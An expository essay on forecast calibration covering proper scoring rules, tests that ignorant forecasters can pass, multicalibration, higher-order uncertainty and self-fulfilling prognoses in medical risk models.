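A forecaster who does know something about the weather may have to hide it to get a good calibration record. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised this objection in 1985. Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on seven days, and all seven stayed dry. On the next three days, the forecaster is correctly certain that it will rain. If the forecaster still says 30% on those days, it will have rained on three of the ten days given a 30% forecast, which makes the record at 30% perfect.

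| Forecast on the three wet days | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.063 |
| 30% (misreported) | 0 | 0.21 |

The misreport removes the calibration error but more than triples the Brier score. It also hurts people who rely on the forecasts. Over the ten days, the umbrella user with a 40% threshold loses nothing if the forecaster is honest but gets wet three times if the forecaster misreports.

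The Brier score discourages this because it is a proper scoring rule, a penalty that forecasters expect to be lowest when they report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and reports r, the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when r = p. Reporting 30% when certain of rain adds 0.7² = 0.49 to the expected penalty for the day. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is also proper. Calibration error is not proper, because the best number to report depends on where the past record is miscalibrated.

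### Can a better test catch the ignorant forecaster?

The obvious remedy is to check calibration on subsets of the record as well as overall. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give the example of a forecaster who always says 50% where the weather repeats two dry days and two wet days forever. The forecasts are calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. But it always rains after two dry days, so the forecasts are not calibrated on those days.

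A checking rule selects days based on what happened before them, and the forecasts must be calibrated on those days. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a forecaster with no knowledge can eventually satisfy any countable collection of such rules, including every rule that a computer program could apply. Collina and colleagues describe an algorithm that puts more weight on the rules the forecaster is currently failing and picks each forecast to reduce the weighted failure. The number of days it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so going from a thousand rules to a million only doubles the number of days.

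Sandroni extended the result in 2003 from calibration to nearly any practical test. The theorem assumes that:

- the tester gives a verdict after a fixed number of days, using only the forecasts made and the weather that followed;
- a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with high probability, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are;
- the forecaster knows the test and may randomise.

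Given these assumptions, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass the test with at least the same 95% probability, whatever sequence of weather occurs. The argument resembles Hart's. If the forecaster knew the probabilities that generate the weather, they could report them and would pass, because the test passes forecasters who report the true probabilities. The minimax theorem then gives one strategy that works whatever those probabilities are.

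Scoring rules don't solve this problem when the tester uses them to set a pass mark. Suppose the tester passes anyone with a Brier score below some limit. If the weather is as unpredictable as a coin toss, an honest expert will say 50% every day and score exactly 0.25, so the limit must be high enough for this expert to pass. But someone who knows nothing and says 50% every day also scores exactly 0.25, whatever the weather, so they pass too.

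Keeping the test secret doesn't help much either. Foster and Vohra point out that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests. If each of those tests passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so does a random choice among them. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2008 that some tests with no time limit do catch ignorant forecasters, but the tester has to ask for predictions that depend on weather nobody has seen yet. Forecasters who announce only tomorrow's chance of rain don't provide these.

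The best assumption to give up is probably the second, that the truth must pass whatever it is. A tester with reason to think the weather is predictable can set a stricter limit, but risks failing an honest expert if the weather turns out not to be predictable. The tester can also do without a pass mark and compare several forecasters' Brier scores on the same days, as with A and B earlier.

### Why the guarantee is still worth having

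The result still holds for a user who knows only the forecast. The proof assumes only that outcome frequencies match the forecasts, so the user has no swap regret even if the forecaster knows nothing.

Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives an example of the practical value of calibration. A large online retailer had used an uncalibrated sales forecast for years, and its buyers had learned to order more than the forecast. When the retailer switched to a much more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped correcting for the old one.

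*Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) shows that a forecaster who knows nothing can keep users' regret low without being fully calibrated. The forecaster aims to be right on average over every range of forecasts, including any range where a user would take the same action. Users' average regret then shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T days, faster than any method can guarantee for calibration error.

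An expert who switched to pure bookkeeping would throw away everything they know about the weather. Foster and Hart (2022) therefore ask in *Calibeating* whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing expertise. Their simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast. For forecaster C, this soon turns 0% and 80% into numbers close to 10% and 60%.

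With hindsight, this correction would lower C's Brier score from 0.172 to 0.15. The surprising part is that it also works day by day, with arbitrary weather and arbitrary original forecasts. If the original forecaster uses k different numbers, the corrected score after t days exceeds the hindsight score by at most

k × (ln t + 1) / t.

For C's two numbers this is 0.016 after 1,000 days. That is less than the 0.022 C loses to miscalibration, so if the frequencies stay as they are, the corrected forecasts are sure to be ahead of C's by then. The name "calibeating" comes from beating a forecaster by the amount of their calibration error. The corrected forecasts need not be calibrated, but a second method, which randomises between nearby numbers, beats the forecaster by that amount and is also calibrated.

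Calibeating also complicates the advice to judge experts by their Brier scores. Someone who knows nothing about the weather except C's forecasts and C's record can get a better score than C, so you can't tell from the scores who gathered the information.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) argues that correcting past errors is a good way to forecast in general. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced the approach in *Defensive forecasting* (2005). It can do more than produce calibrated forecasts. For instance, one such algorithm uses the forecasts of N experts, and after T days its average squared error is at most ln(N) / (2T) higher than the best expert's. With ten experts and 1,000 days, that limit is about 0.001. The algorithm doesn't need to know in advance which expert is best, and the guarantee holds whatever the weather does.

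But how useful this is depends on the experts, and Perdomo and Recht insist that such methods are useful only when compared with meaningful baselines. They show that a guarantee can be empty with the example of a forecaster who must give limits that the outcome stays below 90% of the time. The forecaster can achieve this without looking at any data, by announcing an impossibly high limit nine times out of ten and an impossibly low one the tenth time. In their view, calibration lets people interpret forecasts in the same way and otherwise "doesn't mean much".

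You can learn more from a bad calibration record than from a good one. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who gave probabilities of 65% to optimistic scenarios that came true 15% of the time. Those pundits weren't even correcting for their own past mistakes. The news site FiveThirtyEight gave a 10% chance to each of 107,962 possible outcomes, and 9% of them happened. Readers could have trusted its 10% to mean about 10%, but they would have to compare its Brier score with the score for repeating the base rate, or with a rival's score on the same events, to find out whether its forecasts reflected any knowledge of elections or sport.

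Even taking the numbers at face value is safe only while they stay calibrated. The ignorant forecaster's bookkeeping keeps correcting errors when the climate changes. A hospital model that its developers calibrated once, on past patients, doesn't get these corrections when its patients change.

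## One patient, several calibrated risk estimates

Several models can be calibrated on the same patients and still disagree about one of them. Suppose a hospital's patients fall into four equally large groups with these rates of sepsis:

| | Older | Younger | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Men | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Both sexes | 70% | 30% | 50% |

A model that ignores age and sex gives every patient a 50% risk of sepsis, including a younger woman. A model that uses only sex gives her a risk of 80%, and one that uses only age gives her 30%. All three models are calibrated, since sepsis develops in half of all patients, 80% of the women and 30% of the younger patients. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics at a risk of 40% or more would treat her based on either of the first two estimates, but not the third. The rates for women and men come from an example by Collina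 and colleagues.

The model with the best Brier score may not give her the best estimate. The sex-based model scores better than the model that predicts 50% for everyone (0.16 versus 0.25), but its estimate for her, 80%, is further from the 60% rate among younger women. We can pool the four groups in any way and get a calibrated model by forecasting each pool's average. Her estimate can be as low as 30% or as high as 80%, depending on whom the model pools her with.

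### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases whose outcomes we use to estimate the probability for one case. Höltgen quotes Hans Reichenbach, who observed in 1949 that one event belongs to many such classes, which give different probabilities.

The natural answer for the younger woman is 60%, because it takes both traits into account, but we could also consider more traits. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) lists others that might matter to a life insurer, such as weight, job, marital status and vaccination history. Each one narrows the class and may change the estimate. If we use everything we know about her, she is the only member of the class, and we don't know her outcome yet.

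Assuming that the patient has a true probability doesn't help, because we can't learn it from outcomes. Roth and colleagues compare a world where the chance of rain is 50% every day with one where God picked the wet days at random before time began, so that each day's chance is 0% or 100%. The weather records would look the same in both worlds.

Höltgen separates two versions of the problem. The metaphysical version arises for theories in which each event has a unique true probability, and the epistemic version is about which class to use. He argues that neither is really a problem, because probabilities are constructed through modelling rather than discovered. That may resolve the metaphysical version, but the doctor still has to choose which estimate to act on.

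### Outcomes that look real

Data can't show that a model has found the true probabilities, but they can show that it hasn't. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turn this into a standard for models. For each patient, simulate an outcome by tossing a coin that lands on "sepsis" with the model's probability. Then give a test one patient's record, with either the real outcome or the simulated one, and let it answer yes or no. The model is outcome indistinguishable for a chosen set of tests if

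|Pr[A(x, y, p(x)) = yes] − Pr[A(x, ỹ, p(x)) = yes]| ≤ ε, for every test A in the set,

where y is the real outcome, ỹ is the simulated one and ε is a small tolerance. In the terms used earlier, the tests can't tell the real world from Optimistica, where every forecast is the true probability.

One test checks whether a record describes a woman with sepsis. This is true of 40% of the real records but only 25% of those simulated from the model that gives everyone a 50% risk, so that model fails. The sex-based model passes this test but fails the one for younger patients with sepsis, who make up 15% of the real records and 25% of the simulated ones.

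Ordinary calibration means passing the tests that use only the forecast and the outcome. All three models pass these tests, and Hullman uses this to explain how models can match real outcomes equally well in aggregate and still give the same person different risk estimates.

Dwork and colleagues also vary how much the tests can see. They imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival. The board might see:

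- patients and outcomes only;
- the program's prediction for each of those patients as well;
- the program's answers about any other patient the board cares to describe;
- the program's code.

They prove, under plausible assumptions about computation, that a model may have to be far more complex than the tests at the last two levels to pass them all. They present this as scientific support for letting auditors query a risk model directly instead of showing them only its past predictions.

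### Calibration within many groups

At the second level, where the board sees each patient's prediction, outcome indistinguishability is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced this property, which requires calibration within every group S in a chosen collection:

E[y | p(x) = v and x is in S] = v, for every group S and every forecast v.

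The groups may overlap. If the collection consists of women, men, older patients and younger patients, the sex-based model fails, because only 60% of the younger patients with a forecast of 80% develop sepsis. The only forecasts that pass in this example are 100%, 60%, 40% and 0% for the four combinations of sex and age.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were concerned with discrimination. A lender could give every member of a poor community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The forecasts would be calibrated within the community, but the lender would still turn away members who are likely to repay. Calibrating for a few broad groups is therefore not enough. Calibration for every conceivable group is too much to require, because an auditor can always look back and find people who did better than predicted, some of them by luck. As a compromise, the paper requires calibration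 for every large enough group that a simple computation could have picked out in advance, such as people with a particular combination of four recorded traits.

A developer can reach multicalibration by correcting an existing model one group at a time: find a group and a forecast where the observed rate is different, move those patients' forecasts to the observed rate, and repeat. Starting from 50% for everyone, the corrections could go like this:

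| Correction | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| Women at 50% move to 80% | 0.205 |
| Men at 50% move to 20% | 0.16 |
| Younger patients at 80% move to 60% | 0.15 |
| Older patients at 80% move to 100% | 0.14 |
| Younger patients at 20% move to 0% | 0.13 |
| Older patients at 20% move to 40% | 0.12 |

Each correction lowers the Brier score by the share of patients it affects times the square of the change. For example, moving the risk estimates for women, who are half the patients, by 0.3 lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045. The score can't fall below zero, so the developer can make only a limited number of large corrections.

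With real data, the developer estimates the rates from a sample, and each correction determines which patients share a forecast in the next step. Reusing the same sample for each step can therefore fit the forecasts to chance patterns in it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with methods from differential privacy, which keep the corrections from depending too much on any one patient. They also show that the procedure hardly reduces accuracy, since the squared error rises by less than 6α, where α is the calibration tolerance. But searching a very large collection of groups can take a long time, and they prove that no method can search every such collection quickly.

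Multicalibration also extends the best-response theorem, which covered only rules based on the forecast. Suppose needless antibiotics cost 0.4 and untreated sepsis costs 0.6. A doctor who trusts the forecast of 50% treats everyone and loses 0.20 on average. One who also notices each patient's sex and treats only the women loses 0.10. If the model is calibrated separately for women and men, the theorem applies within each group, so noticing a patient's sex can no longer improve on the best response. (The groups can even depend on how confident the expert is, which matters when the expert has private information.)

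Ordinary calibration already lets one model serve users with different losses. In a post on multicalibration, Hullman explains that a multicalibrated model also lets each user adjust the forecasts with a simple formula and do nearly as well as with the best rule from a chosen class of rules that use the patients' recorded traits.

### How much data this takes

Ordinary calibration is cheap, because a model can always fall back on the base rate and then has only one average to estimate. A calibration error of ε takes about 1/ε² patients. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³, where ε is the largest error in any group, weighted by the group's size. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

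| Calibration error | Patients for calibration | Patients for multicalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 points | 400 | 8,000 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Researchers already had a method that needs only about 1/ε³ patients, so the paper settles the exponent at 3. In its hard case, risk rises along a single scale with about 1/ε steps, and the groups overlap so that a model calibrated in all of them must get nearly every step right. Estimating the risk at one step to within ε takes about 1/ε² patients, and there are about 1/ε steps, which roughly explains the exponent.

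There is an exception when the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks. With k groups, a developer can sort patients into at most 2ᵏ cells by which groups they belong to, then estimate each cell's average. The amount of data required then grows only as 1/ε² but is also proportional to the number of cells, which can be up to four for two groups and about a million for twenty.

More detailed forecasts require data from more patients. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) cites results in which the number of patients needed grows as (1/error)^(d + 2) for a forecast made up of d numbers. The probabilities of seven diagnoses count as six numbers, because they must add up to 100%. Keeping the error to 10 points would then take on the order of 100 million patients, compared with 1,000 for a single probability.

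Several theorists have suggested multicalibration as an easy answer to the problem of communicating uncertainty, but Hullman doubts that it is easy. Some researchers in medical risk prediction call it utopian to expect calibration for every combination of traits, and consider ordinary calibration enough to prevent harmful decisions. Others think multicalibration requires too much data but still recommend looking for groups where a model is badly calibrated. The second position seems more sensible for a hospital, since checking a dozen groups takes far less data than guaranteeing calibration for thousands. Ordinary calibration prevents harm only on average over everyone who gets the same forecast. For example, the sex-based model gives younger men a 20% risk, although none of them develops sepsis.

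### Reconciling two models

Multicalibrated models can still disagree about individuals, because the collection of groups they are calibrated on never includes every group. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) notes that when several models are about equally accurate, it is unclear which one to deploy, and predictions about individuals look arbitrary.

Roth and colleagues show that two people who accept the same data can't remain in this position. Suppose one defends the sex-based model and the other the age-based model, and they count a difference of more than 15 points as a disagreement. The procedure is:

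1. Collect the patients for whom the first model's risk is higher by more than 15 points and, separately, those for whom it is lower by more than 15 points.
2. Compare each model's average forecast in these two groups with the observed rate. In each group the averages are more than 15 points apart, so at least one model must be off by more than 7.5 points.
3. Correct the forecast that is furthest off, taking the size of the group into account, and start again.

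The models here disagree about younger women and older men, and it takes four corrections to reconcile them.

| Group | Observed rate | Sex-based model, before and after | Age-based model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 100% | 80%, 80% | 70%, 70% |
| Younger women | 60% | 80%, 60% | 30%, 60% |
| Older men | 40% | 20%, 40% | 70%, 40% |
| Younger men | 0% | 20%, 20% | 30%, 30% |

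Both models have improved, with the Brier score falling from 0.16 to 0.14 for the sex-based model and from 0.21 to 0.165 for the age-based model. But both still badly underestimate the risk for older women, because both estimates started too low and the procedure only corrects them where they disagree. Roth and colleagues say explicitly that they guarantee only that the models will agree, not that they will be right. The models are also no longer calibrated, although an ordinary recalibration would fix that and, in this example, give everyone the right rate.

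Making two models agree to within ε on all but a share of about α of patients requires data from on the order of 1/(α³ε²) patients who weren't used to train either model. If α and ε are both 10%, that is about 100,000 patients, compared with about 1,000 to estimate a single average for a tenth of the patients. The number doesn't depend on how complex the models are. Developers who insist on a certain type of model, such as a small decision tree, can still end up with two equally good models that disagree, because the corrected model may no longer be of that type.

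Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey who is in the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. They can't tell him his true probability, but they can guarantee that few people are in his position. Because such cases are rare, a hospital could send them to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favourable to the patient.

### Answering for a single decision

Kasey's complaint is close to one that Hullman makes on behalf of doctors. Doctors and their employers may have to show that they weren't negligent in a particular case, which could mean showing that nobody could have made a better or less harmful decision with the information available.

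Calibration doesn't supply that evidence. Suppose a doctor relied on the age-based model, withheld antibiotics from a younger woman because it put her risk at 30%, and now has to explain why she developed sepsis. The model was calibrated, but so was the one that put her risk at 80%. The hospital had also recorded her sex, and a model that used it would have led the doctor to treat her. Whether the doctor was negligent depends on what someone could have known about this patient, and calibration describes only how often the model's forecasts come true.

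Multicalibration and reconciliation would give the doctor better evidence to cite. The hospital could show that the model's estimates were right on average for each recorded group the patient belonged to, or that a rival model estimated nearly the same risk for her. Either would still be evidence about groups, and checking another group might have led to a different estimate.

### Two X-rays at 50%

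A doctor would also want to know why a forecast isn't closer to 0% or 100%. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. It gives 50% for two scans. One is ambiguous, and nobody could make a better prediction from the image. The other clearly shows whether a cast is necessary, but the model can't distinguish the two cases and averages over them.

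Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, because it comes from chance in the outcome, and the second kind epistemic, because it comes from ignorance. The model is calibrated if half of all patients whose scans get this forecast need a cast, whichever kind of uncertainty the scans involve.

Hullman discusses this gap in a post from December 31, 2024, *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*. Calibration removes ignorance in one sense, since the forecasts become indistinguishable from true probabilities. But a single number doesn't show how uncertain we are about the right probability, which is called second-order uncertainty. A Bayesian model can express this with a distribution over the possible probabilities. For the ambiguous scan, the distribution could put all its weight on 50%, and for the unreadable one, it could split its weight equally between 0% and 100%.

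But we observe only the outcome, never the right probability. Hullman cites work by Viktor Bengs and colleagues showing that no loss function rewards honest second-order reports in the way that a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. In the X-ray example, any penalty can depend only on the report and on whether the bone needed a cast. Both scans have a 50% chance of needing a cast, so any given report has the same expected penalty for both. If "certainly 50%" is the best report for the ambiguous scan, it is also the best report for the unreadable one.

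Some proposed loss functions encourage false certainty. One of them averages the ordinary penalty over all the probabilities in the report. With squared error, the report "0% or 100%" incurs a penalty of 0.5 whatever happens, because one of its two numbers is exactly right and the other is off by 1. "Certainly 50%" incurs only 0.25, so a model trained this way learns to report a single probability even when it is unsure what the probability is.

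Bayesian models and ensembles (sets of separately trained models whose disagreement is used to measure ignorance) don't avoid the problem either. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on a large simulated dataset with known probabilities. Both were confident in a region where their forecasts were wrong, because their built-in assumptions didn't fit the data. Another method, designed to report directly how uncertain it was about its own probabilities, remained uncertain in a region where its forecasts were good.

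Hullman still sees value in stating second-order uncertainty openly, even though we can't score it. Doing so helps people communicate what they believe and find out what went wrong with a model.

### Asking two doctors

A researcher who worked on the higher-order calibration paper commented under Hullman's post that we can't determine the right probability if each case has only one label, but that in some settings we can get several. Suppose two doctors independently judge whether each scan shows that the patient needs a cast.

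| The two doctors' answers | Ambiguous scans | Clear scans the model can't read |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 25% | 50% |
| Both say no | 25% | 50% |
| They disagree | 50% | 0% |

Either doctor alone says yes to half the scans of each kind, but the pairs of answers are very different. Let r be the chance that a doctor says yes to a particular scan. Both say yes with probability r², so the share of scans with two yeses gives the average of r². Among scans that all have the forecast m, the variance of r is then

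variance of r = (share with two yeses) − m².

For the ambiguous scans this is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and for the unreadable ones it is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. The variance of r measures the model's ignorance, and the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

m(1 − m) = average of r(1 − r) + variance of r.

The first term on the right is the uncertainty due to chance, and the second is the uncertainty due to ignorance. The total is 0.25 for both kinds of scan, but it comes entirely from chance for the ambiguous scans and entirely from ignorance for the unreadable ones.

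Johnson and colleagues introduced this use of pairs. They train a model to predict the first doctor's answer, then to predict the second doctor's answer given the first. If the model's original prediction already gives the right probability, adding the first answer doesn't change it, so the size of any change shows how much information the model lacked. On a set of small photographs that many people had labelled, this method estimated that missing information better than a variety of existing methods.

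Ahdritz and colleagues generalise this idea to higher-order calibration, which requires that, among all cases with the same report, the true probabilities are distributed as the report states. A report of "0% or 100%, equally likely" is right if half of the scans given that report clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. With k labels per case, a developer can check an approximation whose error shrinks roughly as 1/√k, and two labels per case are enough for the split in the formula above. The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data arose, but it again holds only on average across all cases with the same report.

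*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) studies how many pairs are needed when a model reports a probability m and a variance σ². Its error measure adds the distance between m and the real frequency to the distance between m² + σ² and the real average of r². A model that reports 50% with a variance of zero for the unreadable scans has an error of 0.25, although its ordinary calibration error is zero.

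Without smoothing, no amount of data is sure to reveal this error, for much the same reason that ECE is hard to estimate. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to the model's two numbers, which lets them pool data from similar cases. They can estimate the error from n pairs of labels to within about 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and they prove that no method can improve on 1/√n. Estimating the error to within 0.01 therefore takes on the order of 10,000 scans with two labels each. The rate is the same as for ordinary calibration, so the main extra requirement is the second label for each scan.

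The labels also have to be independent, and they record what doctors say about a scan. If doctors learn the same mistake in training, they will agree on scans they all misread, and the method will count those scans as clear. Many medical outcomes can't be labeled twice because, as Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge, a health outcome happens only once per patient. They explain that no method can get around this for cases the model can't tell apart.

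### Does the difference change a decision?

Suppose an unnecessary cast does 0.4 units of harm and going without a necessary one does 0.6. If there is a 50% chance that a cast is needed, putting one on does 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 units of harm on average and leaving it off does 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the doctor should choose the cast for both scans. The average harm of an action depends only on the average probability, so a doctor who must choose immediately and goes by expected utility can ignore second-order uncertainty.

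That changes if the doctor can ask a colleague to look at the scan first, at a cost of 0.05. For the scan that only the model can't read, the colleague sees the answer and the doctor makes no mistake. For the ambiguous scan, the colleague's opinion is no better than a coin toss. If the two kinds of scan are equally common, the average costs are:

| Rule | Unreadable to the model | Ambiguous | Average |
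|---|---|---|---|
| Put on a cast at once | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always ask a colleague | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Ask only if the model is ignorant | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 |

A calibrated 50% isn't enough for the third rule, because the doctor also needs the model to identify which kind of scan it has. The kind of scan also matters for negligence, since a doctor who could easily have asked someone is in a weaker position than one whose colleagues would have been just as unsure.

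However, better information doesn't always improve decisions, just as a better forecast didn't help the person who carried an umbrella every day. Adding age to the sex-based model improves its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.12, but a doctor who prescribes antibiotics at 40% or more has an average loss of 0.10 with either model. Women's risks become 100% or 60%, depending on age, so the doctor still treats all of them. Men's become 40% or 0%. The doctor now treats the men at 40%, but at that risk treating and not treating have the same expected loss.

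A new test also differs from a second opinion on the same evidence. A finding that is ambiguous on an X-ray may be clear on a more detailed image, so "chance" here means chance given what the X-ray shows. Even if a model correctly reports that all the remaining uncertainty is chance in this sense, its report doesn't show whether the doctor should order the more detailed scan.

When nobody can collect a second label, as with sepsis, a hospital can still check whether some of a forecast's uncertainty is ignorance by dividing its past patients by another trait or test result. Among patients with a forecast of 50%, the total uncertainty is 0.25, and dividing them by age and sex shows that at least 0.13 of it was ignorance. The remaining 0.12 may be chance, or recording another trait may reduce it further. Johnson and colleagues point out that this kind of error is easier to bound from below than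 from above, so the hospital can find out that its model is missing something but will have trouble ruling this out.

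## A prognosis that makes itself come true

A cancer patient's survival can depend on the treatment, and the treatment can depend on the forecast. The best-response theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the user's action has no effect on the outcome. That assumption holds for a broken bone, which either needs a cast or doesn't, whatever the doctor decides.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to give it only to the patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy,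 even though their tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones do.

The example has no survival rates, so here are some invented ones, for 100 patients of each kind:

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 40% |

The model is perfectly calibrated on past patients, who all had radiotherapy. The centre now gives radiotherapy only to patients with a forecast above 50%, and 20 more people die.

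Medical researchers often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. With only two forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher forecast and the share of deceased patients who had the lower one. It rose from (60/100 + 60/100) / 2 = 0.60 before the change to (60/80 + 80/120) / 2 = 0.71 after it.

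| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors out of 200 | 100 | 80 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |

The AUC and the Brier score improve because patients with fast-growing tumours now die more predictably. Only the calibration error gets worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination.

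A centre that noticed the error might retrain the model on recent patients. The forecast for fast-growing tumours would drop to 20%, which would make the model perfectly calibrated again and improve its Brier score to 0.20, but patients with these tumours would still get no radiotherapy.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Here that would keep the forecast at 40%, still below the threshold.

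Doctors do use prognosis in this way. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook treatment that would probably be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, survival among stem-cell transplant patients could fall because they no longer receive it. Improvements in ECMO that might have helped them would also go unnoticed.

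### When using a model does harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after doctors start using it as before. They call it harmful to a group if that group's outcomes get worse. Their results cover a simple setting:

- the model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth;
- doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat only the group with a forecast above some threshold;
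- the mix of patients stays the same.

In this setting, using the model causes harm exactly when it takes treatment away from a group that benefits from it or leads to treatment for a group that it hurts. This condition doesn't include the model's accuracy on past patients, so even excellent validation results can't rule out harm.

To interpret a change in AUC, we need to know the old treatment policy. Treatment changes for only one group, so a rise in AUC means either that the group with the better prognosis is doing even better or that the other group is doing even worse. We can tell which by using the old policy to see whose treatment changed.

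| Patients treated under the model | Treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad prognosis | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad prognosis | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example is in the top row. A hypothetical example for the bottom row has 100 people with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk, none of whom take a preventive drug. Doctors then start giving the drug to the high-risk group, which halves their risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer. If a hospital withdrew the model because its AUC fell, those heart attacks would no longer be prevented.

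In the paper's simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The table is meant to check whether a model already in use did harm, and van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend it for approving new ones. It also doesn't apply where doctors were already treating only some patients.

### Calibrated before and after

A hospital might require the model to stay calibrated once doctors use it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the same setting, a model calibrated on past patients meets this requirement only if, in each group, either the treatment doesn't change or it has no effect on the outcome.

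The proof is short. If the model is calibrated before and after, each group's survival rate equals its forecast both times, so it hasn't changed. But for each group,

change in survival = change in share treated × effect of treatment on survival,

and this is zero only if one of the two factors is zero. For fast-growing tumours, the change in survival is (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20) = −0.20.

The paper concludes that a model calibrated before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. That seems too strong, since the centre wanted to reduce side effects. If it had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed the same, the model would have stayed calibrated, and 100 patients would have avoided a useless treatment. But the centre couldn't have known from forecasts of 60% and 40% that it should choose this group.

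The proof also requires the two groups to have different forecasts. If several groups share a forecast, a new treatment could help some and hurt others while leaving their average survival unchanged. "Before" means the period just before the model came into use. The retrained model, which forecasts 20%, is calibrated on its training data and stays calibrated afterwards, because withholding radiotherapy is already the policy by then.

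### Current care and possible actions

The model's 40% is the survival rate of patients with fast-growing tumours under current care. To choose a treatment, the centre needed two other numbers. In the notation of causal inference, they are

P(survival | x, do(radiotherapy)) and P(survival | x, do(no radiotherapy)),

where x is what the doctor knows about the patient, and "do" means that every patient like this one gets the stated treatment, not just those whose doctors happened to choose it. For fast-growing tumours the probabilities are 40% and 20%, so radiotherapy adds 20 percentage points. For slow-growing tumours both are 60%, so it adds nothing.

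This also explains an apparent conflict with clinical statistics. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) reviews a proof that decisions based on a calibrated model are not harmful, meaning no worse on average than treating everyone or no one. The comparison uses net benefit, a score that weighs correct treatments against needless ones. Like the best-response theorem, net benefit takes the recorded outcomes as fixed.

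*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Its developers had hoped that low-risk patients could safely stay at home. But patients with asthma had done well because they often got intensive hospital care, so sending them home would probably have made their outcomes worse. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a similar problem. Some people look low-risk because similar patients later started treatment.

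Adding treatment as an input to the model doesn't solve this. A New Zealand model based on more than 400,000 people gives one woman an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease if she takes blood-pressure drugs and 8% if she doesn't. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that this is no reason to stop the drugs. The likely explanation is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the drugs and also raised patients' risk. A model built only from untreated patients would have the same flaw.

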